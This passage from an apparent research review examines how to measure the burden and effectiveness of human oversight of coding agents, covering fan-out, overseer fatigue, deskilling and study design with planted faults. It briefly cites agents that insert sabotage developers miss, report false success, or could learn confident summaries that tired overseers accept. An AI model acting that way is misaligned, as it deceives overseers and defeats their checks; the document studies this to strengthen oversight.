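The fan-out formula treats agents as identical and independent, but coding agents often work on the same files or need each other's results. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. Adding an agent can therefore increase the time the others need, an effect the formula leaves out.

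A more serious difficulty is that a coding agent's neglect time may end without anyone noticing. A user can see that a robot has hit a tree and stopped, but a coding agent that misunderstands a requirement may keep working and report success. In the invoicing example, the agent's work became unacceptable when it wrote the wrong rule for refunds, but the developer found out only when she read the code. A log would show how long the agent was active, but it would not show how long its work remained acceptable.

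Olsen and Goodrich recognised that their robot could appear effective by moving quickly towards its target while entering a dead end. Its user could often see the dead end on the map, but software faults can be much better hidden. Long and colleagues cite *Coding with "Enemy"* (2026), in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted in their code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code. Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, but neither necessarily stops the agent from running.

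Careless oversight makes fan-out look better, as it does with other measures of human effort. If the overseer in the example stops reading the agents' work and cuts each interaction from four minutes to one, her calculated fan-out rises from 6 to 21.

Checking takes a much larger share of the time with a coding agent than it did with the robots in the maze. In the invoicing example, the agent worked for about 16 minutes without the developer, she spent about 38 minutes on its work, and six minutes passed before she noticed it had finished. That gives a fan-out of 16 ÷ (38 + 6) + 1, or about 1.4. Removing the six-minute wait would barely raise the fan-out, so a dashboard would not help her much unless it also made the code quicker to check.

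An agent that runs longer also tends to produce more for someone to check. If each interaction takes two minutes plus six seconds for every minute the agent has worked, an interaction after 20 minutes of work takes four minutes, as in the original example. The table compares this assumption with a fixed interaction time of four minutes.

| Neglect time | Fan-out if interaction always takes 4 minutes | Fan-out if checking grows with the work |
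|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 16 | 8.5 |
| 4 hours | 61 | 10.2 |

If checking time grows this way, fan-out cannot exceed 11, however long the agent runs. The limit would be far lower if the supervisor read all of the agent's output. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that generate about 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those speeds, a minute of continuous output takes six to nine minutes to read, and fan-out is below 1.2.

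Overseers avoid that limit by reading selectively. Reliable tests could make this safer, but only if the overseer knows which faults the tests can catch, since the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the automatic checks.

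## Surveys, interviews and field studies of overseers

Most experiments so far lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, which is too short to show whether overseers are worn out by the end of the week, stop caring about the job after a month or lose the skills it requires. Researchers look for these slower effects by surveying people about their work, interviewing them or following them for months. Few of these studies record how many faults people let through.

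### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of 1,488 US workers at large companies. About 14% of the workers reported "AI brain fry." The paper defines this as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

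Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI. Workers who did a lot of it reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers who did little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. "Brain fry" was also more common among people who felt AI had increased their workload. Bedard and colleagues suggest that heavy oversight and a larger workload both make people accountable for more results from more tools in the same time.

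The figures depend on what counted as oversight. The CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI use* describes it as how much direct monitoring tools need from a worker, for instance when the worker monitors several agents. But Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. By these examples, someone who lets an agent run unchecked does very little oversight, so part of the difference in fatigue could come from how carefully people check. Brain fry may also not be specific to agents. iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) reports rates of 26% in marketing, 17.8% in engineering and 5.6% among legal professionals.

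The percentages are also hard to interpret without the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, averages of 4.00 and 4.56 differ by 14%. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead, the same answers would average 3.00 and 3.56, a difference of 19%.

People reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools and much lower productivity when they used four or more. This doesn't show how many agents one person can oversee, because a single coding tool can run many agents. People in chaotic jobs may also use more tools, so the tools themselves may not explain the lower productivity. Self-reported productivity is also weak evidence, since the developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

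Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout. This is compatible with the results on fatigue, because burnout questionnaires mostly cover physical and emotional distress, whereas Bedard and colleagues describe acute mental fatigue as the result of pushing attention and working memory past their limits. The same tool could therefore reduce burnout while increasing mental fatigue.

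A single survey can show that many workers report this fatigue and that these reports are associated with close monitoring, but not which came first. Tired people may find the same monitoring more tiring, and demanding jobs may involve both more monitoring and more fatigue. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. The first group had only about 200 people, so the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percentage points. BCG also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on adopting AI and Bedard recommends redesigning roles and training staff.

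Studies that follow people over time better show the order of events. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study led by University of California, Berkeley researchers at a US technology firm with 200 staff. The researchers found that AI increased people's workload and that more burnout followed. Employees processed more information and had a weaker boundary between work and the rest of their lives. One firm can't show how common this is, but the result makes it less likely that the BCG survey only picked up people who were already tired.

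### How developers say they oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, some maintained a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent run. They did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the changes and looking at test results.

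Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. In the interviews, however, developers reacted to rough cues such as an unusually long run, which suggests that people can also interrupt without watching closely. The researchers suspect that these developers did not need to watch closely because they gave their agents small tasks. One developer had also found that correcting an agent that had gone wrong rarely worked, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

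Developers had particular trouble understanding code they had not written. One who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, first spent quite a bit of time working out the code. Each correction also meant more reading, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault. If a change takes 12 minutes to read and the agent needs three corrections, a developer who rereads everything each time spends 48 minutes reading, but an interaction count would show only three short prompts.

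To keep up, developers used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why it is attractive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its code | The plan is much shorter | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are quicker to read than code | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skimming summaries, diagrams or parts of the code | Large changes take too long to read in full | Small errors are easy to overlook |
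| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer can't judge the work | Nobody with the right knowledge has checked it |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". In a log, this would look like a thorough review. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident if their answers agreed, which helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

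The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce too much for anyone to check in full. Interviews can't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through, but experiments suggest that at least two of them are risky. People who accepted a web agent's wrong answers often found its process reasonable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most silent defects went unresolved in code that had passed its tests.

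The developers were heavy users, mostly at well-funded technology companies, and their accounts are more than a year old. Agents now run longer, which makes it riskier to leave all the checking until the end. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, which partly explains the division into four kinds of work.

### What overseers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the marks, which they found slow and frustrating. Afterwards they thought checking a selection would make more sense, such as tests with zero or full marks, or those of students who might have failed because of an error.

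The participants then worked in groups of three to draw the interface they would have liked. They wanted a clearer idea of their role, more information about the AI's weaknesses, a chance to contribute something useful, and contact with other people. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. One participant wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". One group drew a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues.

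To stop people from going back to grading everything, two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark and provided only a button to finish the task. Nobody could calculate an acceptance rate from this design, even if it improved oversight.

These designs show what people wanted after a short trial. The researchers did not test whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors, and some could make oversight worse. For example, one group added a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, but the researchers warn that a human-like AI may bias its overseers.

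### Three months of reading conversations

Some of the same researchers later tried several of these ideas in a real job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors' 159 students discussed statistics exercises with an AI assistant. Alongside their teaching and marking, the tutors had to review at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

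The tutors mostly found the workload manageable, but they called the task repetitive, boring and tiring. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. They brought up the task less and less at their weekly meetings as the term went on. A questionnaire about workload alone could have missed this loss of interest.

The tutors also felt little sense of mastery. Only one tutor's ratings rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some fell, although people usually feel more competent with practice. The tutors did not know whether their comments affected the assistant. For most of the term the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them influence what students saw. The tutors also had no agreed standard for good answers, and one noticed making opposite judgements in different conversations. Sterz and colleagues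 list causal power among their conditions for effective oversight. These tutors largely lacked it, which may have reduced their motivation.

The work was isolating too. Tutors could not talk to the students whose conversations they read, and the original interface gave them no way to discuss these conversations with other tutors. Some had already begun sharing anonymous examples through private channels.

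In week 9, the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and read responses to their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which one said created "a sense of community". Mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But seven of the eight rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page may have made tutors more aware of how isolated the task still was. Tutors also rated the work as somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because their other duties and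 their own studies became busier towards the end of term.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. All the changes arrived together and there was no comparison group, so the ratings can't show which change helped. The researchers also did not measure whether the tutors noticed more of the assistant's mistakes. A filter that lets people choose interesting conversations could make the job more pleasant but leave mistakes in dull conversations unnoticed.

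After the redesign, overseers were still unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can't solve this problem alone. Someone also has to decide how the assistant should behave, and the people who run it have to act on what overseers report.

### Does oversight wear away the skills it needs?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the lasting damage is to people's skills. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about automation that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails.

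In their account, an agent takes over work that a person used to do, and the person's skill fades. She then finds it harder to judge the agent's work and approves more of it on superficial grounds. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, simple summaries that a tired overseer will accept, which weakens her oversight further.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many experiments show that people rely too much on automated systems. Mitchell and colleagues cite the developer interviews as evidence that oversight deteriorates, but the interviews show only that developers take shortcuts. They don't show that developers used to check more carefully. The paper also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't show that they had lost any ability, because they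 may have been doing less of the writing. The effect on training is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential feedback loop.

To show that skills fade, researchers need to follow the same people over time. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed staff for a year at a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning cancer radiotherapy. The tool drafts a treatment plan, which specialists review and adjust, much as a developer reviews an agent's code. Planning became 15% faster and the specialists' confidence rose. But after a few months, one said "My intuition is rusting", and another participant admitted accepting suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them.

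The study involved 42 people in interviews, workshops and sessions where they thought aloud as they worked. It is good evidence that experts can become worried about their judgement while the usual measures of performance improve. But the evidence that their skills declined comes from their own accounts, not from a test of how well they planned without AI. Passi worked on both this study and the developer interviews, so the three papers are not fully independent support for the argument.

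Two studies of colonoscopy measured doctors' performance without AI. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study that compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal and not an established effect, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

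Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear decline. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
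|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, but the results don't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth, which would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience, which could have masked a decline, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors averaged only about 134 examinations each with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of using it for years.

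It therefore remains unclear whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, and the answer might not apply to people who oversee agents. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still performs the examination herself, whereas a developer who delegates most of her coding gets much less practice at it. Her coding skills might therefore fade faster, though she also gets more practice at reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programming skill mattered more than experience with agents for catching silent defects, so practice at overseeing agents may not make up for any loss of coding skill.

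Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they must authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Neither point shows that adaptation is impossible, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their earlier results. Overseers at work may not, because they rarely find out which faults they let through.

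Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. If overseers need that practice to stay competent, the hours they spend on it are part of the time oversight takes, even though logs of an agent's sessions would not include them.

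## What a study of scalable oversight should measure

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how well people oversee AI or the burden it places on them. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight among the field's open problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, notes that studies of how much AI improves people's performance also lack design standards, and refers researchers to the rules for clinical trials. The existing evidence is still enough to design a useful study. Suppose a research team wants to know which of two methods of overseeing a coding agent to recommend. It needs to measure the burden each method places on people and how many faults each lets through, in conditions that resemble real work.

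The tables below label each measure. "Established" means that researchers in some field use it routinely. "Proposed" means that a recent paper recommends it for overseeing AI. "Synthesis" means that it follows from the evidence but that no cited source puts it forward in this form. Advice with neither a label nor a named source is also synthesis.

### A minimum set of measures

| Measure | How to collect it | Standing |
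|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent instructing, reading, answering, waiting and recovering | Record the screen and put every minute into one category | Timing is established; these categories for agent overseers are synthesis |
| Number and timing of switches | Note the time of each switch between the agent and other work, and who started it | Established in research on interruption |
| Rated workload | Use the standard NASA-TLX after each condition and report all six scales | Established |
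| A workload measure that isn't self-report | Time people's responses to a small vibration | Established in research on driving; White and colleagues adapted it to reading code |
| Faults caught, faults missed and sound work rejected | Plant known faults among sound work | Established in radiology; Mitchell and colleagues proposed it for agents |
| Change over the session | Compare the first third of the session with the last | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues for review times and approvals; synthesis for the whole set |

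A study should start timing before the agent starts work, because the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did some of their oversight while choosing settings and planning the task. Logs can't be used to sort the time into categories, because they don't show whether a person was reading or away. Participants can instead label a screen recording afterwards, as the programmers in the study of Copilot did, and a researcher should label part of it independently. The participant and the researcher will probably disagree on some labels. Dissanayake and colleagues report that two of the researchers behind *Looks Fine to Me* agreed 75% of the time when they separately coded 24% of their data on messages and tests.

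Researchers should separate idle waiting from waiting that people fill with other work, as the developer with the invoicing software mostly did. For recovery, they should report both the time until a person's first action in the earlier task and the time until the person regains their earlier pace, because published studies differ widely in which point they count as recovery.

A count of the agent's questions can't replace a list of switches, because it doesn't show whether the questions came in batches.

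The workload questionnaire should keep its standard wording. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports "cognitive load" as the sum of five ratings: mental demand, effort, pace, stress and confidence that the task was correct. This sum is not comparable with a standard NASA-TLX score. It also combines effort with confidence, so a tool that made people wrongly sure of their code could appear to reduce their load.

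The vibration task is cheap and has an international standard. Under the standard, researchers discard responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and count a miss if no response comes within 2,500 milliseconds. White and colleagues estimated that with 20 participants they had an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 6%, so a small study can use this measure. Researchers also need a comparison period with no agent running.

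An overseer has caught a planted fault only if she identifies it. Someone who rejects a faulty change because she dislikes its formatting hasn't caught the fault, so participants should give a short reason for every rejection. Researchers should record separately whether the participant then fixed the fault.

To measure change over a session, researchers should place several faults at random positions in each person's session. They can then compare each person's later results with their earlier ones, which Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did not allow. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could be a sign of fading attention, but people also get faster with practice. The catch rate helps distinguish the two, although practice can also hide the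 effect of fatigue on the catch rate.

### Additions for studies that last months

Most studies of people working with AI are short and done in laboratories, as Faas and colleagues point out in their three-month study of tutors. A longer study can also measure effects that take more time to appear.

| Measure | How to collect it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without the agent | Test people on unaided work at the start and every few months | Established in medicine |
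| Quality of the job | Ask how stimulating and tolerable the work is, and about mastery, autonomy and connection with others | Established in research on work design; Faas and colleagues applied it to oversight |
| Requests for evidence | Check whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Changes in the agent's style | Check whether its reports become more confident or easier to skim as overseers tire | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues |
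| Real faults that got through | Have experts recheck a random sample of accepted work | Audits are proposed; random sampling for this purpose is synthesis |
| Hours of upkeep | Log training, breaks and practice without the agent | Synthesis |

The random recheck matters because a catch rate for planted faults applies only to the kinds of fault that researchers thought to plant. The experts who do the recheck also miss faults, so their count is a minimum for the number that got through.

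### Real people, baselines and other work

Simulated overseers are useful for choosing which methods to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives AI overseers recommendations with planted errors and measures the overseers' sensitivity and criterion. A team could use such a test to discard a display that makes overseers more suspicious but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, though people may react to the display differently.

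Simulations can also suggest what a study should measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, sending the reviewer every risky action can be less safe than sending only some, because the reviewer starts approving without thinking. That result depends on how fast the researchers assume people tire. Only a study with people can measure how fast they actually tire and the human costs of oversight.

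The study also needs baselines. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving "synergy", where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To show synergy, a study must compare their joint performance with that of people working unaided and with the AI's unchecked work. Recchia and colleagues likewise argue that an oversight method should beat simple deference to the model. Deference takes no time, which makes it a demanding baseline for human effort.

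People in a study of scalable oversight may be unable to do the task unaided, since the point is to supervise work they couldn't check alone. Researchers can still give people a fixed time without the agent and record how far they get, while experts establish the right answers, as in the sandwiching design. Researchers should assign people to this condition at random and pay them for their time rather than for finished tasks. Otherwise people who depend on AI may drop out, as some did in METR's follow-up trial.

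Participants should have other work to do while the agent runs. Without it, they have nothing to return to after answering a question, and a method that interrupts them constantly may look as good as one that leaves them alone. It should be work whose pace researchers can measure, such as proofreading or entering invoices. If resources allow, half the sessions should omit the other work, because a method might do well only when people can give it their full attention.

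### Session length and fault rate

Ninety minutes is a reasonable minimum for a session. In Mackworth's experiments, people began to miss more signals after half an hour, so the last third of a 90-minute session falls well after that point. In longer sessions, however, people stop trying or leave. Dissanayake and colleagues had no usable result for the last of six tasks from two of their 36 participants, and suspect this was because the session was ending.

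The fault rate is the hardest thing to choose. Rare faults are realistic, but the study needs a very large number of tasks to include enough of them. The table shows the work needed to present 90 faults with each of two methods, if checking a task takes 20 minutes with one and 12 minutes with the other.

| Share of tasks with a fault | Tasks per method | Total hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 960 |
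| 20% | 450 | 240 |
| 50% | 180 | 96 |

A fault rate of about 20% is a workable compromise for the main comparison, though it probably makes both catch rates too high, because people miss more faults when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect). A smaller group could work at 5% to show roughly how far the catch rates fall. With 400 tasks, this group would see only 20 faults, enough to detect a large drop but not a modest one. An organisation that can plant faults in its employees' ordinary work, as the mammogram study did, can keep faults realistically rare without paying for extra hours of checking.

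### How many faults to plant

Suppose that the team expects one method to catch 30% of planted faults and the other 50%. If each fault goes to a different person, the number needed for each method is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With 24 faults per method, as in Microsoft's final study of a web agent, that chance would be only about 30%. Smaller differences require far more faults, such as nearly 1,600 per method to distinguish 45% from 50%.

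*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false findings set bad precedents. At that threshold, the study would need about 150 faults instead of 90.

The number also rises if the same people check several faults each, because a careful person tends to catch most of hers and a careless person tends to miss most of his. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the number of faults by

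1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of faults per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different faults. With six faults each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. The team would need 180 faults and 30 people per method, instead of 90 faults and 15 people.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for overseeing agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 of the 35 people with two usable silent defects resolved one and missed the other. About 17 would be expected to do so if the two outcomes were independent, so the correlation in that study was probably small, but 35 pairs are too few to be sure.

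If every participant uses both methods, differences between people affect the comparison less, and the study may need fewer participants. But practice and suspicion carry over from the first method to the second, so half the participants should start with each.

A study should use a variety of faults. If 90 people all face the same fault, the result shows only how well people catch that one. Catch rates in *Looks Fine to Me* varied widely between tasks, and the pilot had not revealed the difference. Using a few dozen different faults, with the same set for both methods, would be safer.

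A team that sees no misses at all needs another calculation. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of catching every one of n faults is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ n

If an overseer catches all n faults in a test, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3/n. An overseer who catches 30 faults out of 30 could still have a miss rate of 10%. After 90 out of 90, the limit is about 3%, and a claim that people miss fewer than 1% of faults requires 300 catches in a row. The same rule applies to the random recheck of accepted work. If experts find nothing wrong in 100 changes, up to 3% of accepted changes could still be faulty.

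The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, so ten faults that three people each check don't count as 30 trials. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a company can rely on an agent and its reviewers, also treats repeated runs of one case as a single case. A system passes its test only if the lower limit of the confidence interval for the system's reliability reaches the target.

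### Comparing two methods without hiding the trade-off

Suppose that, in a study, method A takes 20 minutes of a person's time per task and catches 50% of faults, while method B takes 12 minutes and catches 30%. At the workplace that wants to use one of them, 5% of tasks contain a fault.

B saves eight minutes per task. It also misses more faults, an extra 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 per task, or one in every hundred tasks. The two methods cost the same when

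cost of a missed fault = (20 − 12) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20) = 800 minutes

B therefore requires less work than A overall only if a missed fault creates less than 800 minutes of work, or about 13 hours. That threshold falls as faults become more common, from 4,000 minutes if 1% of tasks contained a fault to 200 minutes if 20% did.

Adding a baseline of accepting everything unread changes the comparison. The table gives the average time per task in minutes, including time lost to missed faults.

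| Cost of one missed fault | Accept unread | Method B | Method A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| 800 minutes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2,400 minutes | 120 | 96 | 80 |

When a missed fault wastes less than 800 minutes, not checking takes the least total time, and when it wastes more, A does. B is never the best choice on these figures, because both methods catch faults at the same rate per minute. An overseer could match B's average time and catch rate by using A on 60% of tasks and not checking the rest, and would probably do better by picking the riskiest tasks for A. A study that compared only A with B would miss this because it would leave out the option of not checking.

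The 800-minute threshold is also imprecise. With 90 faults per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in catch rates runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points, so the threshold could be from 470 to 2,700 minutes. False alarms also affect the threshold, which would rise to about 890 minutes if A rejected 10% of sound work, B rejected 4%, and each false alarm took another 15 minutes to sort out.

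Testing each method with two or three time limits would give a fairer comparison. B might catch 55% of faults if people spent 20 minutes on it, which would make it the better method despite its lower score at 12 minutes. Shlegeris wanted oversight research to improve this trade-off between quality and time.

These sums leave out workload. B's shorter checks might be more intense, and an overseer might manage four hours a day with A but only two with B. Nobody has established how to convert a workload rating into minutes. Hu and colleagues faced a similar problem with reasoning tokens and key presses, and reported the two side by side because the units differ.

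Other researchers do combine everything into one score. The Agentic Oversight Index, which Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose for personal agents, is

index = U − λP

Here U is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the burden on the person compared with doing the task without AI, and it can include supervision time, the number of interventions, the difficulty of the decisions and the load of being accountable for them. The weight λ sets how much a unit of burden counts. Suppose one agent has a value of 0.8 and a burden of 0.5, and another has a value of 0.6 and a burden of 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the first agent scores 0.55 and the second 0.50. With λ at 1, the first scores 0.30 and the second 0.40, so the ranking reverses. Readers who see only the index can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the agents or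 from the researchers' choice of λ.

A total can also leave out missed failures. The simulated overseer in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) has a trust score that rises whenever it watches a run and finds no problem. At the starting trust level it watches half of the runs, and at the highest level only one in 20. Its burden is the number of runs watched plus twice the number of interventions, all divided by the total number of runs. Failures in unwatched runs add nothing, so an overseer that watches very few runs has a very low burden. The researchers report the number of failures alongside the burden. Without that number, watching less would look like an improvement even if the overseer missed more failures.

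A study should report time, workload and misses separately before it calculates any total. If it does give a total, it should show the result for several weights. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this with four penalty weights for five AI supervisors that watch other agents. The supervisors ranked in the same order at every weight, although only three of the ten differences between pairs were statistically significant. Imai and colleagues, who subtract cost from quality, also varied the weights and found that their main conclusions held.

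Chatrath and colleagues show why separate figures are useful. They compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about medical records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the questions correctly. But to reach a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers needed review.

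That calculation assumes a reviewer success rate, so Chatrath and colleagues also suggest reporting the lowest rate that still meets the target. Suppose a company accepts 70% of an agent's answers unread, and 80% of those are correct. To reach 76% overall, its reviewers must get at least (0.76 − 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ 0.3 = 67% of the remaining answers right, before any allowance for sampling error. A study with planted faults can show whether real reviewers reach that level after an hour of work.

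### Expense, interference and comparability

The obvious objection to such a study is the time it takes. At a fault rate of 20%, the main comparison takes 240 hours of checking, before any allowance for people who check several faults. Most teams that develop oversight methods have far fewer hours available, which is partly why they count turns.

Researchers can avoid some of the cost of such a study. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, and screen recording is nearly free, though labelling the recordings takes time. When people check work only after the agent has finished, researchers can save each run once and show it to many participants. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes using data that a work platform already collects as a signal of its operators' workload. Researchers need to test such signals against a direct measure of workload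 first, or the signals will have the same weaknesses as interaction counts.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that its 33 guidelines will be too demanding for some teams. It still advises against adopting only some of them, because a strength in one part of a study can't make up for a gap in another. The same reasoning suggests that a team with little money should compare fewer methods and keep all the measures. A team that can't afford even that can still publish a count of turns, if it claims only to have reduced the number of turns.

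A more serious objection is that measuring oversight changes it. Vibrations make overseers more alert, planted faults can make them suspicious, and a recording may make them more conscientious than usual. Researchers can check for some of these effects by leaving the vibrations or the recording out of a random half of the sessions. Any remaining effect should matter less to a comparison of two methods than to claims about everyday work.

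Measuring overseers in a workplace can also harm them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve it. If employees know that short reviews count against them, they will leave the window open for longer. Employers could limit both problems by giving managers only group averages and by treating a missed planted fault as a reason for a break, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, instead of a reprimand.

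The last objection is that results from different studies won't be comparable anyway, because the tasks, people and faults all differ. There is plenty of evidence for this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists seven objective measures of how people rely on AI, from accuracy to how often they switch to the AI's answer. Most of the studies it covers recruited crowd workers, who may behave differently from professionals checking their own company's code.

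More measures would let other researchers recalculate the results, provided that each study publishes its raw figures: minutes in each category, the time of every switch, all six workload ratings, and the four counts of faulty and sound work accepted and rejected. They still won't make the catch rate for a tax rule comparable with that for a mammogram. Several teams could also give their participants the same small set of faulty tasks to show how much the participants differ in skill.

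*Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating each finding in one sentence that gives the people, the task, the comparison, the size of the effect and the length of the study. For methods A and B, that sentence might be: "In 90-minute sessions where one change in five was faulty, professional developers who checked billing code with method B spent eight minutes less per change than those who used method A, reported similar mental demand, and caught a share of the planted faults that was 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 6 to 34)."
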